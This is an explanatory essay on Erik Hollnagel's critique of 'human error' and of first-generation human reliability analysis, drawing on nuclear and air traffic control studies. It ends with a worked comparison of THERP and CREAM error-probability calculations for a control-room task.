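# Erik Hollnagel's critique of "human error" and of first-generation human reliability analysis

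## What Hollnagel objected to, and the 1993 book

Erik Hollnagel is a Danish psychologist and safety researcher. Since 1983 he has argued that "human error" is a judgement people make about an action after it has turned out badly, not an explanation of why someone acted that way. He has also criticised the older methods of human reliability analysis (HRA), the branch of safety engineering that estimates how likely people are to fail at tasks on which a system's safety depends. The two criticisms are connected, because if "error" is not a distinct kind of event, it is hard to say what an estimated probability of error refers to.

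Hollnagel worked in the field he criticized. When he published his main book on the subject in 1993, he was at Computer Resources International, a Danish firm. A biography on the PreAccident Investigation Podcast lists later posts at the British company Human Reliability Associates, the Halden Reactor Project in Norway, and universities in Sweden and France. By 2019, when PSNet published *In Conversation With… Erik Hollnagel, PhD*, he was a professor of patient safety.

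### Why regulators wanted a number for the operator

A probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) is a calculation of how likely an accident is, based on the probabilities of the events that lead to it. The analyst starts with a failure, such as a break in a cooling pipe, and identifies the safety functions that must then work to keep the reactor core cool. The analyst maps the possible sequences in a diagram called an event tree, which branches according to whether each function works or fails. A second diagram, the fault tree, is used to trace each failure back to particular pumps, valves and power supplies. The analyst then multiplies the probabilities along every path that ends in damage and adds up the results.

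Some invented figures show why the operator matters. Suppose the pipe breaks once in 1,000 years, the automatic pump then fails one time in 100, and an operator who should start a backup pump by hand fails one time in 10. The core then loses its cooling once in a million years. If the operator fails only one time in 1,000, it loses its cooling once in 100 million years. An analyst who leaves the operator out has in effect assumed either that the operator always succeeds or that the operator never does.

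According to *An Overview of the Evolution of Human Reliability Analysis* (Forester, Cooper and colleagues, 2009), by the mid-1960s the US Atomic Energy Commission wanted each plant to survive every "credible" accident. In practice that meant one bad event followed by the single most troublesome failure of an active component. Officials later worried that some combinations of failures were more likely than the single failures they had planned for, and that with more reactors running, even rare events would add up to a real public risk. So the Commission ordered the Reactor Safety Study, also known as WASH-1400, the first large-scale use of probabilistic risk assessment (PRA). The analysts had good methods for hardware but very little for people. They included some simple models of human action and argued that operators probably did more good than harm. Later reviewers criticised how thin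 this part of the study was.

HRA was meant to fill that gap. The human actions that matter to a PRA include a technician forgetting to restore equipment after a test and an operator's response during an emergency. In the early days, Forester and colleagues write, the PRA team gave a list of such actions to an HRA specialist, who assigned each one a human error probability (HEP), often without much contact with the rest of the team. The best-known HRA tool was THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction, which Alan Swain developed at Sandia National Laboratories and described with Guttmann in a 1983 handbook for the US nuclear regulator. An analyst using THERP divides a task into actions, gives each a probability of failure, and adjusts it for conditions such as stress.

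Mosneron-Dupin, in *Human centered modeling in human reliability analysis*, warned that designers who cannot trust HRA will have to replace human actions with automatic ones, which are easier to assess, even where automation is not the best way to run the plant. The article also conceded that safety studies hardly dealt with "errors of intention", in which an operator does the wrong thing believing it is right.

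### From Bellagio to the book

In 1983 Neville Moray and John Senders organised a NATO conference on human error at Bellagio in Italy. *State of science*, a 2021 review of research on error by Read, Shorrock and colleagues, picks out two of the conference's position papers. In one, David Woods asked researchers to look "behind human error" at how design leads people into it. In the other, Hollnagel questioned whether human error existed as a phenomenon at all. He wanted researchers to study how people decide and act, allowing for the ordinary variability of their performance. In its extreme form, this was an objection to the conference itself, because the organisers had assumed that human error was an observable phenomenon.

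Woods's point had a long history. In 1942 Alphonse Chapanis, a young psychologist with the US Army Air Force, looked into why B-17 bombers so often crashed on landing. The switches for the flaps and the landing gear were identical and close together, and busy pilots were retracting the wheels when they meant to move the flaps. Chapanis put a small rubber wheel on one lever and a wedge on the other. Fitts and Jones extended this work in 1947, and they already put "pilot errors" in quotation marks. But a psychologist can accept all this and still hold that the pilot made an error, caused by the cockpit's design. Hollnagel's doubt went further, and it is much harder to test because redesigning a lever would not settle it.

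Ten years later, Hollnagel extended this doubt to engineering in *Human Reliability Analysis: Context and Control* (1993). The subtitle names the ideas he wanted analysts to work with. Most of the field did not share his view. A textbook by Sanders and McCormick from the same year, quoted by Read and colleagues, still defined error as "an inappropriate or undesirable human decision or behaviour".

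### Unwanted consequences and the survey of estimates

Hollnagel begins with performance, reliability and unwanted consequences. He wrote that "there is no such thing as human error", a line Massaiu (2006) quotes from the book in *Human error and models of behaviour*. Hollnagel's best-known evidence is a survey of published estimates of the share of incidents due to human error, which ranged from about 20% to about 80%.

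Hollnagel thought it unlikely that the fourfold difference between the estimates reflected a real change, such as machines becoming more reliable and leaving people responsible for a larger share of the remaining failures. The estimates all came from 1960 to 1990, and he did not believe that work with machines had changed enough in those three decades to produce such a difference.

Massaiu, a researcher at Halden, adds explanations for the spread in the estimates that do not depend on whether error exists. The surveys covered different industries, including nuclear power, aerospace and weapons, and counted different groups of people. Most concentrated on operators, but some included designers, maintenance staff and managers. He accepts that these differences account for much of the spread, but maintains that estimates for front-line operators in a single industry would still differ widely,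 because researchers have never agreed on what "error" means.

The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 shows how much the counting rule matters. According to Forester and colleagues, plant staff had taken standby pumps out of service before the accident, and designers had wired a control-room light to show the signal sent to a valve rather than the valve's actual position. Operators then misunderstood the state of the reactor. If a light like that alone caused a smaller incident, the incident would count as an equipment failure in a survey of operators but as a human error in a survey that included designers.

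Hollnagel used the same looseness to argue for a higher figure. Data from the American nuclear industry attributed 51% of 180 "significant" events in 1983 and 1984 to human performance. Forester and colleagues credit him with observing that the real fraction must be higher, since many of the other events came from deficient designs and badly made equipment, and people design and make equipment. Followed to its end, that reasoning brings the share close to 100%, and a category that covers nearly every incident doesn't help distinguish one from another. Forester and colleagues also cite Hollnagel as a source for the general agreement that 60% to 90% of system failures come from erroneous human actions. Read and colleagues found that authors in safety-critical fields still commonly give a share between 50% and 90%, depending on the field.

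The survey is good evidence that the people doing the counting did not share a definition, but much weaker evidence that there is nothing to define. Doctors who disagreed about what counts as a fever would report very different rates of fever, even though their patients would still have temperatures. Massaiu draws the milder lesson that we should keep the term, define it clearly, and limit where it applies. That seems right based on the survey alone.

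### Cognition, procedures and context

In the middle chapters, Hollnagel discusses why analysts need models of how reliable cognition is, what assessing human reliability consists of, and which scientific problems it faces. "Cognition" here covers noticing, diagnosing and deciding, as opposed to visible actions such as turning switches. Ed Dougherty, an American risk analyst who had used and taught the older methods, adopted some of Hollnagel's vocabulary before the book came out, in an article he submitted in 1992. Dougherty (1993), in *Context and human reliability analysis*, credits Hollnagel with the distinction between "procedural" and "contextual" HRA.

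In the procedural approach, the analyst describes a finished task as a sequence of actions, then assumes that the task's reliability corresponds almost one to one to the reliability of those actions. Dougherty's main example was THERP. Hollnagel's was the step ladder, a model by the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen that presents decision-making as a series of stages. Hollnagel's criticism therefore extended beyond THERP to models that used the language of cognitive psychology but still divided a task into steps.

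The procedural approach has no objective rule for when to stop dividing a task into steps, a fault Dougherty called notorious. In an invented example, an analyst gives "start the backup pump" a failure probability of 1 in 100. A colleague divides the same task into finding the panel, reading the label, turning the switch and checking the flow, and gives each step a probability of 1 in 100. The chance of at least one failure is now 1 − 0.99⁴, or just under 4%. An experienced analyst would choose smaller figures for smaller steps, but that requires judging what the total should be, which the division into steps was supposed to determine.

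Other analysts had stopped using steps and read the probability of failure off a curve, according to how much time the operators had. Dougherty thought this worse. When operators had plenty of time, the curves gave probabilities so small that analysts had to impose a floor, such as 0.00001, and the method required no apparent analysis of what the operators were doing.

Dougherty describes a case from the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio that shows what a contextual analysis would have to capture. During an emergency, the operators did not carry out a step that their written procedure required but that no nuclear plant had ever used. They were working on another remedy, which they believed would make the step unnecessary, and it succeeded. The regulator judged the omission an unsafe act and shut the plant for 14 months. The utility later rewrote the procedure to match what the operators had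 done, because it turned out to be safer. An analyst who scored the operators against the original procedure would record a failure. Dougherty thought their action was not an error and was even the best one available, though he agreed that it was unsafe because they had knowingly taken a risk with the reactor. To predict such a choice, an analyst has to know what the operators believed, what else they were trying to do and how fast events were moving.

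Hollnagel proposed the contextual control model to describe all this. Read and colleagues, whose summary also draws on a 2005 book he wrote with Woods, describe three parts. Competence is the range of actions available. Control is how orderly the performance is, ranging from scrambled to strategic. Constructs are what is known or assumed about the situation. The parts work in a loop, in which the current understanding directs the next action and the results of that action change the understanding. Unlike most of the other models that Read and colleagues compare, Hollnagel's does not list ways to go wrong, such as a lapse of memory or a misread situation. This is consistent with his view that errors are not a separate kind of thing.

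A PRA needs a number at the end, so a model has to be developed into a method that can produce one. The book's sixth chapter covers what Hollnagel called the Dependent Differentiation Method. His lasting contribution to method came later, with the Cognitive Reliability and Error Analysis Method (CREAM) of 1998, the most cited of the human error methods that Read and colleagues reviewed. Dougherty, writing before the book appeared, noted that contextual HRA did not yet have a way of producing probabilities. He also suspected that once it did, it might be indistinguishable from existing methods that rate a handful of influences on performance, because analysts of both kinds would have so little data. That is a serious worry for Hollnagel's programme, because understanding a situation better does not by itself show how often people fail in it.

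### "First generation" and "second generation"

The generation labels are usually credited to Dougherty rather than Hollnagel. In his 1990 article "Human reliability analysis – Where shouldst thou turn?", in *Reliability Engineering and System Safety*, Dougherty called for a second generation of methods, which made the existing ones, above all THERP, the first. The call had little immediate effect, and by 1992 he was complaining that it had gone "all but unheard". Dougherty used "second generation" for methods he wanted but did not yet have, so the label is not evidence that newer methods are better, although the word "generation" suggests they are.

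Swain himself listed shortcomings in HRA, including poor data, little proof of accuracy and a lack of psychological realism, in an article on the state of the field that ran directly after Dougherty's in the same issue. Rasmussen had been uneasy for longer, even though Hollnagel used his step ladder as an example of what was wrong. In 1974 Rasmussen and Jensen studied people solving real problems at work and found that they often behaved quite differently from the careful, rational problem-solver whom psychologists tended to study.

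Neither Swain nor Dougherty was arguing, as Hollnagel did, that there is no such thing as human error. Swain wanted better probabilities, and Dougherty said he did not mean to discard the old methods. Dougherty thought Swain was "fundamentally correct" to start by analysing the task in a nuclear control room, where operators follow written emergency procedures, because any mistake there is a departure from the procedure. He was also content to use THERP for simple slips, such as a technician working on the wrong piece of equipment.

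## Counting errors in an air traffic control simulator

In September 2000, two observers, a controller and a cognitive psychologist, tried to record every error that three experienced controllers made in an air traffic control simulator at Brétigny, France. They watched each controller for 60 minutes, using the same list of error types. Eurocontrol, the European organisation for the safety of air navigation, had commissioned the work. In *The Emperor's New Clothes* (2001), Hollnagel and the French safety researcher René Amalberti used the results to argue for avoiding the term "human error". Amalberti also co-wrote Eurocontrol's own account, *The Investigation of Human Error in ATM Simulation* (Isaac, Duchenne and colleagues, 2002). The two accounts describe the same sessions but give different error counts.

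| Session | Controller, 2001 account | Psychologist, 2001 account | Both, 2001 account | Controller, 2002 account | Psychologist, 2002 account | Both, 2002 account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 11 | 6 | 41 | 15 | 4 |
| 2 | 16 | 9 | 1 | 24 | 13 | 2 |
| 3 | 8 | 12 | 0 | 11 | 24 | 1 |
| Total | 54 | 32 | 7 | 76 | 52 | 7 |

The observers agreed on 7 of 79 errors (9%) in the 2001 account and on 7 of 121 observations (6%) in the 2002 account.

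Three hours with one pair of observers is a tiny sample, and the two observers were not equally able to notice things. The psychologist knew little about air traffic control and watched from behind. The observing controller sat beside the controller at work and could also hear the planning controller, who coordinates with neighbouring sectors. The controllers being observed were also new to the equipment. Hollnagel and Amalberti gave them a week's training on the interface, while Isaac and colleagues list two, five and two weeks of experience with it.

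Eurocontrol also used the sessions to test "free routing", in which aircraft fly straight across a region instead of following fixed airways. Isaac and colleagues concluded that errors were very hard to identify because there was no settled practice to compare the controllers with.

Their appendix prints all 121 notes, and many do not describe a mistake by the controller. Some record pilots' mistakes, one is a complaint that the system is slow, and number 100 reads "Beginning of the recording". Some pairs of notes may describe the same event. In the third session, the observing controller wrote that a clearance had gone to the wrong aircraft, and the psychologist wrote nearly the same thing, but the table counts these as two observations. The printed notes have no times, so a reader cannot check whether they refer to the same event. Merging such pairs would raise the agreement, but about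 36 pairs would have to be merged for it to reach half.

### What the controllers said afterwards

After each session, the observers played the controller a video and asked about the events that had stood out. In the first session, both observers had noted that the controller might have transferred aircraft to the next sector too soon. The controller explained that this was deliberate, because it left more attention for the remaining aircraft. The psychologists who reviewed the notes then reclassified the early transfer as a way of preventing errors.

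That transfer was one of the seven observations both observers made. According to the interview notes, three more of the seven were also deliberate. One controller left a flight's path on the screen as a reminder, and also ignored two calls from a pilot while finding out whether a military zone was active. Another made a strategic choice that set off an alert. So even when the observers agreed, they were often wrong about what the controller was doing. This is better evidence for Hollnagel and Amalberti than the low overlap, because a second observer with the same training might have made the same mistake.

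The controllers' explanations are not perfect evidence either. People watching themselves on video have a motive to find a plan in what they did, and one controller could not choose between three explanations for a puzzling event. There were also plain lapses, which are hard to describe without a word like "error". One controller marked an aircraft as needing attention, then forgot to clear it to descend, leaving it in conflict with another aircraft until a colleague noticed.

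Eurocontrol ran a second exercise in May 2001, this time with controllers who knew their sectors. After each hour of work, a controller and a psychologist spent about two hours agreeing on which events to raise, and then interviewed the person they had watched. From six sessions they collected 101 observations, which they sorted into 15 correct actions, 68 "performance adjustments" and 18 "performance deviations or errors". In one adjustment, a controller waited two minutes before sending an aircraft back to its route, in order to combine two instructions and save time on a busy radio frequency.

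One of the 18 deviations was another early transfer. This time the controller admitted that waiting 20 seconds would have been better, because the early transfer left the next controller wondering whether a conflict had been solved. An observer who knew only that the transfer was early could not have told this case from the deliberate one at Brétigny.

Observers were told to note anything striking, including work done well, so the 68 adjustments do not mean that they made 68 false reports of error. Seventeen of the 18 deviations were errors, a rate of nearly three an hour, which Isaac and colleagues considered similar to the rates reported for experts in other fields. The observers had agreed on their list together, so the exercise did not test whether two people working separately would have found the same 17 errors.

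### One word for a cause, an action and an outcome

Hollnagel and Amalberti argue that the word "error" can refer to a cause, an action or an outcome. Suppose a shop assistant types 90 instead of 9 and overcharges a customer. The manager might say that an error at the till caused the overcharge, that typing the extra zero was an error, or that there is an error on the receipt. Someone counting errors could reasonably record one error or three.

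The Brétigny notes have this problem. They contain three entries for a single flight: a wrong exit level, a wrong next sector and a transfer to the wrong sector. The psychologists later treated the wrong level and the wrong sector as consequences of an earlier action they had no data on. Isaac and colleagues found that the notes as a whole mixed events, such as a warning from a neighbouring sector, with aircraft states and controllers' actions.

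This is a good reason to distrust an error count that does not define its unit, but a weak reason to drop the word "error", since an analyst can choose one meaning and stick to it. In 1998 Hollnagel himself argued for classifications that separate what an observer can see, such as an action that comes too late, from its inferred cause. Massaiu agrees that the separation helps, but points out that even "too late" is not a neutral description, because it depends on some idea of the right time.

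### Working back from the effect

Hollnagel and Amalberti also object to inferring a cause from its effect. Even if a controller's error would set off an alarm, an alarm does not prove that the controller made an error, since other things can set it off.

At Brétigny, the simulator sounded an alert when two aircraft might come too close. The observing controller attributed one alert to the interface, and both observers described another as unjustified. The psychologists who reviewed the notes for errors nevertheless assumed that both alerts were consequences of earlier erroneous actions, "without knowing anything about them", and recorded the alerts that way.

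An action can still be a cause, even though people often get causes wrong. If the controller who forgot the descent clearance had given it in time, the aircraft would probably not have been in conflict. Investigators can sometimes test such claims by changing something and seeing whether the outcome changes, as Chapanis did when he reshaped the levers in the B-17.

The third argument is that investigators stop looking for causes when it suits them, such as when they find a familiar cause or one they can fix. In the first Brétigny session, a controller transferred several aircraft late. The controller had wanted to resolve a conflict before handing them over, but was busy and had spotted the conflict late. The simulation's free routes may also have made conflicts harder to see. An investigator could name any of these as the cause. The psychologists narrowed the cause to a failure of memory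 or a late decision, but could not decide between the two.

The same difficulty affects the explanations that Hollnagel's allies prefer. *Behind Human Error* (Woods, Johannesen and colleagues, 1994) opens with a parable about an operator who types the wrong number and blows up a machine. Some critics blame the managers and designers instead. The managers and designers reply that they had deadlines and budgets and did not know what would happen. Someone in the crowd reminds the critics that they have the benefit of hindsight, and they have no good answer. Ending the explanation at "bad design" is also a choice, though often a useful one, because a designer can change a switch more easily than a person's memory.

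### Hindsight and standards

Woods and colleagues see attributing error as "fundamentally a social and psychological process" rather than an objective, technical one. People who know that an action ended badly judge it more harshly, even though careful decisions sometimes turn out badly and careless ones often do no harm. Woods and colleagues want investigators to treat an apparent error as the start of their work and ask what the person knew at the time and what else they were trying to do.

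Eurocontrol's categories depend partly on results. A deviation resembles an adjustment, except that its actual or potential outcome differs from what the controller intended or expected. In one case, a controller gave no instruction when an aircraft was catching up with another at the same level. The controller was relying on the planning controller to arrange things with the next sector, but had been too busy to speak to them. The observers recorded this as a risky adjustment, but they would surely have called it an error if the aircraft had come dangerously close.

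The disagreement at Brétigny more likely came from the observers' definition of error than from hindsight bias, because they took notes as events unfolded and there was no accident to colour their judgement. The definition covered any action or inaction that "potentially or actually results in negative system effects", so each observer had to predict what an action might lead to. The observing controller could often do this early, while the psychologist usually waited for a visible consequence or for someone to say something.

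Massaiu accepts that error is a judgement but denies that this makes the term useless. He defines human error as falling short of an intended goal, or more generally as a mismatch between what happened and some standard. One of his examples is a driver who crosses a junction while the light is red. The standard is that drivers stop at red lights, so crossing was an error whether or not the driver hit anyone. The standard can also be the person's own intention, as when an operator means to open one valve but opens the one beside it.

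This definition allows for Hollnagel and Amalberti's fourth argument, that an observer cannot classify an action without its context. Massaiu says that the same action can be exemplary in one situation and a gross mistake in another. He would also expect observers to disagree at Brétigny, where the standards were unsettled. He finds some support from the other side in a 2003 passage by Woods and Richard Cook, which he quotes, saying that the chosen standard is a kind of model of good practice "before outcome is known".

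Massaiu's reply works less well when standards conflict. In the second exercise, a procedure required the controller to assign speeds to two aircraft flying one behind the other. The controller skipped this because they were the same type, in the same wind, and the radio was busy. This violated the written procedure but achieved the controller's aims. Massaiu sensibly wants analysts to settle on a standard first, but analysts who choose different standards will then get different counts without miscounting. He has justified using the word "error", but not the idea that there is a single correct number of errors in an hour's work.

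### Whether trained coders agree

*Validation of the Human Error in ATM (HERA-JANUS) Technique* (Isaac, Lyons and colleagues, 2003) describes a larger study that tested a later version of Eurocontrol's list. The first part, in 2000, had 27 participants, including incident investigators, human factors specialists and air traffic control experts. They classified errors that the researchers had already marked in real incident reports. Without the marks, participants might have picked different events, which would have made the comparison useless.

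The researchers measured how many participants chose the most popular answer. For the detailed type of error, the average was 59%. For the mental process behind it, the average was only 38%. They also calculated kappa, a measure that corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (Pₒ − P_c) / (1 − P_c)

Here Pₒ is the observed agreement and P_c is the agreement expected by chance. If two coders agree on 60% of cases and would agree on 50% by chance, kappa is 0.1 / 0.5, or 0.2. Kappa is 1 when they agree on every case. The values in the study ranged from 0.13 to 0.30.

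Isaac and colleagues describe kappa values of 0.40 or less as "poor", yet their summary reports "high agreement". The values were statistically significant, but this shows only that agreement was better than chance.

In 2002, seven people with five days' training and experience of at least seven analyses did better. Their average agreement ranged from 60% on mental processes to 81% on broad types of error, though the researchers did not calculate kappa this time. Experience may help, but the participants were still classifying errors that someone else had picked out. When the researchers surveyed trained users about the technique's drawbacks, four responses were that it was hard to identify or define the error.

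Differences in profession do not seem to explain all of this disagreement. *Coding ATC incident data using HFACS* tested another error classification, the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System, in military air traffic control. Controllers and human factors specialists both showed low consensus on its categories. *Assessment of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS)* (2016), however, found the system reliable, both between coders and when the same coder repeated the work. Poor agreement is therefore not inevitable, but good agreement would not settle Hollnagel's deeper doubt, since people can learn to apply a bad category consistently.

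### Performance variability instead of error

Hollnagel and Amalberti proposed that, instead of studying error, researchers study how human performance varies and how people control that variation. People constantly adjust their work to the time, information and equipment they have. These adjustments usually succeed, but Hollnagel holds that the same adjustments sometimes produce failure. On this view, an investigator who looks only at failures will misunderstand them, because the people involved may have been working as they always do.

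Read and colleagues describe earlier research along similar lines. In 1963 Buck studied train drivers' normal work as well as their failures. In 1997 Rasmussen proposed that pressure to be efficient and the wish to save effort gradually push people's behaviour towards the limits of acceptable performance. Read and colleagues conclude that the field should shift its focus from individual error to the failure of whole systems. But they acknowledge that a system merely functions, and that people decide whether the result counts as a success or a failure. Identifying a system failure therefore still requires judging the result against somebody's expectations.

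In *Safety-III* (2026), the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson objects that variability matters for safety only when behaviour moves outside safe boundaries. She agrees that people usually vary their work for very good reasons, and she wants designers to keep the system safe even when someone crosses a boundary. She objects partly to the vagueness of Hollnagel's 2014 definition of safety, under his Safety-II approach, as having as many things as possible "go right". Leveson replies that a chemical plant can meet its daily quota, which is something going right, while releasing toxic chemicals.

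She also doubts that people can learn safety mainly from success. Accidents are rare, so a dangerous practice can work for years and make everyone more confident in it. Failures reveal which of the designers' assumptions were wrong.

The risk ratings from Eurocontrol's second exercise give some support to both Leveson and Hollnagel. The observers judged 49 of the 68 adjustments to carry no risk, which fits Leveson's view that most variability is not a safety problem. The other 19 were risky, as were 10 of the 18 deviations and one of the 15 correct actions. Someone who studied only the deviations would therefore have missed 20 of the 30 risky observations, which is a strong practical argument for watching ordinary work, as Hollnagel recommends. Deciding which adjustments to discourage still requires a limit of the kind Leveson asks for, such as how close two aircraft may come when a controller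 skips the speed instruction.

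## One control-room task calculated by THERP and by Hollnagel's method

A reactor is losing coolant through a small leak, and an operator has to keep the pressure and temperature of the remaining coolant within safe limits. The operator reads the pressure off a chart recorder and the temperature off a digital display, compares both with a curve on a graph, and adjusts the heaters. A copy of the graph hangs from the side of a computer terminal. Someone double-checks the work after this part of the written procedure.

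Bell and Swain used this task in a guide to THERP that the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, published in 1983. The operator's error probabilities below are theirs, but the allowances for stress and for the second check are illustrative.

### Dividing the task and looking up the figures

An analyst using THERP starts by listing the errors that could plausibly occur. Bell and Swain listed four: forgetting the task altogether, misreading the pressure, misreading the temperature and misreading the graph. They excluded choosing the wrong heater switch, because the plant had grouped and labelled its switches well. They also excluded turning a switch the wrong way, because the operator would see the effect almost at once.

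Hollnagel objects to this first step. An engineer can divide a pump into a motor, a seal and a valve, test each one, and work out how often the pump will fail, because the parts behave much the same in any pump. By 2005 Hollnagel was arguing that human activity does not divide up in this way. For example, an operator who misreads the pressure may notice the mistake a moment later because the temperature doesn't fit. Swain and Guttmann (1980) titled one section of a draft of their *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* "The Human as a System Component". The title alone is weak evidence that they saw operators as being like pump parts, since the same chapter covers stress, working hours and badly designed control panels.

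Next the analyst looks up each error in the handbook's tables. The chance of forgetting an item in a long procedure with no boxes to tick is 0.01. The chance of misreading a chart recorder is 0.006, a digital display 0.001 and a graph 0.01. The analyst then draws a tree that branches at each possible error. The operator must avoid all four errors, so the chance of success is 0.99 × 0.994 × 0.999 × 0.99, or about 97.3%, and the chance of failure is about 2.7%. The tables also give a margin for each figure. For the 0.01 it is a factor of three either way, so the real value could plausibly be from about 0.003 to 0.03.

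At this point the analysis drops much of the actions' context. Bell and Swain write that, for forgotten steps, "the nature of the task does not affect the probability", so they use 0.01 again for the next job in the procedure, partly closing four valves. Yet an operator dealing with a leak is surely less likely to forget the coolant pressure than a minor valve. The figure also covers only forgetting, so it could not have predicted the omission at Davis-Besse, where the operators left out a step because they thought they had a better remedy.

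Still, Bell and Swain paid more attention to the control room than this criticism suggests. They noticed a similar-looking switch beside the row of four valve switches, and allowed for an operator mistaking it for one of the four. They also treated closing the four valves as a single task, because the operators thought of it that way. A THERP analyst can learn a lot about the context but has few ways to include it in the calculation.

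A training course from Idaho National Laboratory, a US government laboratory that develops HRA methods, warns analysts against applying THERP's tables to the wrong kind of task. THERP's error probabilities for routine, repetitive operations range from 0.003 to 0.01 per operation. The first movement of Mozart's piano concerto K. 453 has 3,996 critical keystrokes, so these figures would predict between 12 and 40 wrong notes at every performance. Concert pianists play fewer wrong notes than that. A pianist who has practised the whole piece does not play each keystroke as a separate operation, a point close to Hollnagel's own objection to dividing up tasks.

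### Stress and the second operator

The analyst now adjusts the error probabilities for performance shaping factors. THERP has multipliers for three of them (stress, the type of task and the operator's experience), and according to Idaho National Laboratory the multiplier can be 1, 2, 4, 5 or 10. If the analyst doubles all four probabilities because a leak is stressful, the chance of failure rises from 2.7% to 5.3%. Multiplying them by five instead raises it to about 13%.

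Hollnagel objects that context changes what people do, not just how often they make the same errors. A busy operator might decide to rely on memory instead of looking at the graph, or leave the heaters alone while dealing with something more urgent. Doubling the probability of misreading the graph does not account for either choice.

Suppose a colleague doing the second check would miss an error one time in 10, the figure in a simplified version of THERP that Swain produced later in the 1980s. If that check were completely independent of the operator's work, the chance of an uncorrected error would be 5.3% × 0.1, or 0.53%.

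But a colleague who has stood beside the operator, looking at the same chart, may well make the same mistake. THERP has five levels of dependence for this. If N is the chance that the colleague would miss an error when working independently, the chance after the operator has already gone wrong is N for zero dependence, (1 + 19N)/20 for low, (1 + 6N)/7 for moderate, (1 + N)/2 for high, and 1 for complete dependence. With N at 0.1, the results are:

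| Dependence | Chance the colleague misses the error | Chance of an uncorrected error |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 10% | 0.53% |
| Low | 14.5% | 0.77% |
| Moderate | 22.9% | 1.2% |
| High | 55% | 2.9% |
| Complete | 100% | 5.3% |

Moving from zero to high dependence makes an uncorrected error 5.5 times as likely, though nothing about the operator, the displays or the procedure has changed. Analysts choose the level by considering factors such as how closely the two tasks are related and how soon one follows the other. One analyst could defend choosing high dependence because the two people work side by side, and another could defend choosing low because the check comes later.

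Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, point out that each dependence formula is a weighted average of N and certain failure, with a weight on certain failure of 5% for low dependence, about 14% for moderate and 50% for high. Swain and Guttmann documented no technical basis for these weights and recommended revising them when data became available, but analysts have used them unchanged for more than 40 years.

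Yang and Park tried to estimate the weights from student operators starting up a simulated reactor. For eight pairs of actions they got weights from 20% to 100%, but each estimate depends on only one or two trials in which a student failed at both actions. They also assumed that a student would fail at an action only one time in 1,000 if nothing had gone wrong earlier. In the pair with the lowest weight, students who had failed at the first action failed at the second 20% of the time. If these students would have failed at the second action 20% of the time anyway, the dependence was zero. The experiment therefore offers a possible way to replace the old weights, but doesn't yet provide new ones.

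### Diagnosis, deliberate choices and data

The calculation so far assumes that the operators know they have a leak and are following the right procedure. Bell and Swain acknowledge that most of the figures in the tables apply only to actions that follow rules. For diagnosis, they refer the analyst to a separate model, a time curve of the kind Dougherty disliked. It estimates the chance that the whole crew has still not recognised the problem a given time after a clear sign of it appeared.

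Wrong but deliberate actions were harder still. Gertman, Blackman and colleagues (1992) explain in *INTENT* that risk assessments usually left them out because analysts found them hard to anticipate and had no method for estimating their probabilities from existing data.

Boring (2012), in *Fifty Years of THERP and Human Reliability Analysis*, defends THERP against the charge that it ignored cognition, context and errors of commission (doing the wrong thing rather than leaving something out). The handbook discusses all three, and later researchers built new methods on those discussions. This historical correction is fair, but it doesn't help an analyst who needs a probability for a mistaken decision, because THERP's tables mostly cover slips and omissions.

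Swain's group at Sandia spent the 1960s collecting error rates, mainly from nuclear weapons assembly. Kelly and Boring (2009), in *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)*, a course for the NRC, list the sources for the handbook's tables as reactor control rooms, bomb-building, chemical processing and expert estimates. Using the weapons data for a control room assumes that someone assembling a weapon misreads a gauge about as often as a reactor operator does. That assumption gets weaker as the situation becomes less like routine work.

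### The same task in CREAM

Hollnagel's own method, CREAM, has a basic and an extended version. In the basic version, the analyst does not look up the chance of misreading a graph. The analyst rates nine "common performance conditions", which describe the situation as a whole. Bedford and Bayley (2008), in *Sensitivity analysis of the CREAM method for Human Reliability*, list the conditions and the possible ratings. Here is one plausible set for the leak, assuming it happens at night to an experienced crew:

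| Condition | Rating | Effect on reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation | Efficient | None |
| Working conditions | Compatible | None |
| Displays, controls and support | Tolerable | None |
| Procedures and plans | Appropriate | Improves |
| Number of simultaneous goals | More than capacity | Reduces |
| Available time | Temporarily inadequate | None |
| Time of day | Night | Reduces |
| Training and experience | Adequate, high experience | Improves |
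| Crew collaboration | Efficient | None |

The analyst then counts the conditions that improve reliability and those that reduce it, after applying some rules for conditions that affect each other. The rules change nothing here, so the count is two of each. Hollnagel's chart converts that count into one of four control modes, and each mode has a range of failure probabilities:

| Control mode | How people choose their next action | Probability that an action fails |
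|---|---|---|
| Strategic | With time to consider wider goals | 0.000005 to 0.01 |
| Tactical | By following a plan or procedure, with some improvising | 0.001 to 0.1 |
| Opportunistic | By habit or by whatever stands out, with little planning | 0.01 to 0.5 |
| Scrambled | Haphazardly | 0.1 to 1 |

Two of each puts the crew in the tactical mode, so the chance of failure is between 0.1% and 10%. All five THERP results, from 0.53% to 5.3%, fall inside that range, so CREAM gives no reason to think any of them is wrong.

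A range this wide is not much use in a risk calculation. In the invented example of the broken pipe, the chance of losing the core's cooling was a hundred times higher at the top of the tactical range than at the bottom. An engineer deciding whether to pay for another pump would want to know which end is closer to the true probability.

Hollnagel meant basic CREAM as a screening method to find tasks that need a closer look, but it may not separate tasks well enough even for that. When Bedford and Bayley worked through all 31,104 combinations of ratings, 52% came out as tactical and 37% as opportunistic. They also point out that the control mode depends only on the nine conditions, so flicking a well-labelled switch and diagnosing an unfamiliar fault get the same probability range under the same conditions. THERP's figure for forgetting a step also doesn't depend on what the step is for.

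### Extended CREAM and Hollnagel's change of mind

Extended CREAM gives a single failure probability. The analyst divides the task into activities, decides whether each one mainly involves observation, interpretation, planning or execution, and picks the most likely of 13 types of failure. Each type has a nominal probability, from 0.0005 to 0.2, which the analyst multiplies by weights for the nine conditions.

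This is very close to what Hollnagel had criticised, because the analyst again divides the task, looks up a standard probability and multiplies it to allow for context. Bedford and Bayley say that the conditions in extended CREAM work mathematically much like performance shaping factors. The analyst's judgement matters even more here than in the choice of dependence, because choosing a different type of observation failure can change the nominal probability, and therefore the result, by a factor of 70.

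The calculation can also give a probability above 1. For execution failures, the combined weight can be as high as 4,800. Multiplying even the smallest nominal probability, 0.0005, by 4,800 gives 2.4, which the analyst has to replace with 1. Across all the combinations that Bedford and Bayley tried, nearly 10% of the results were 1.

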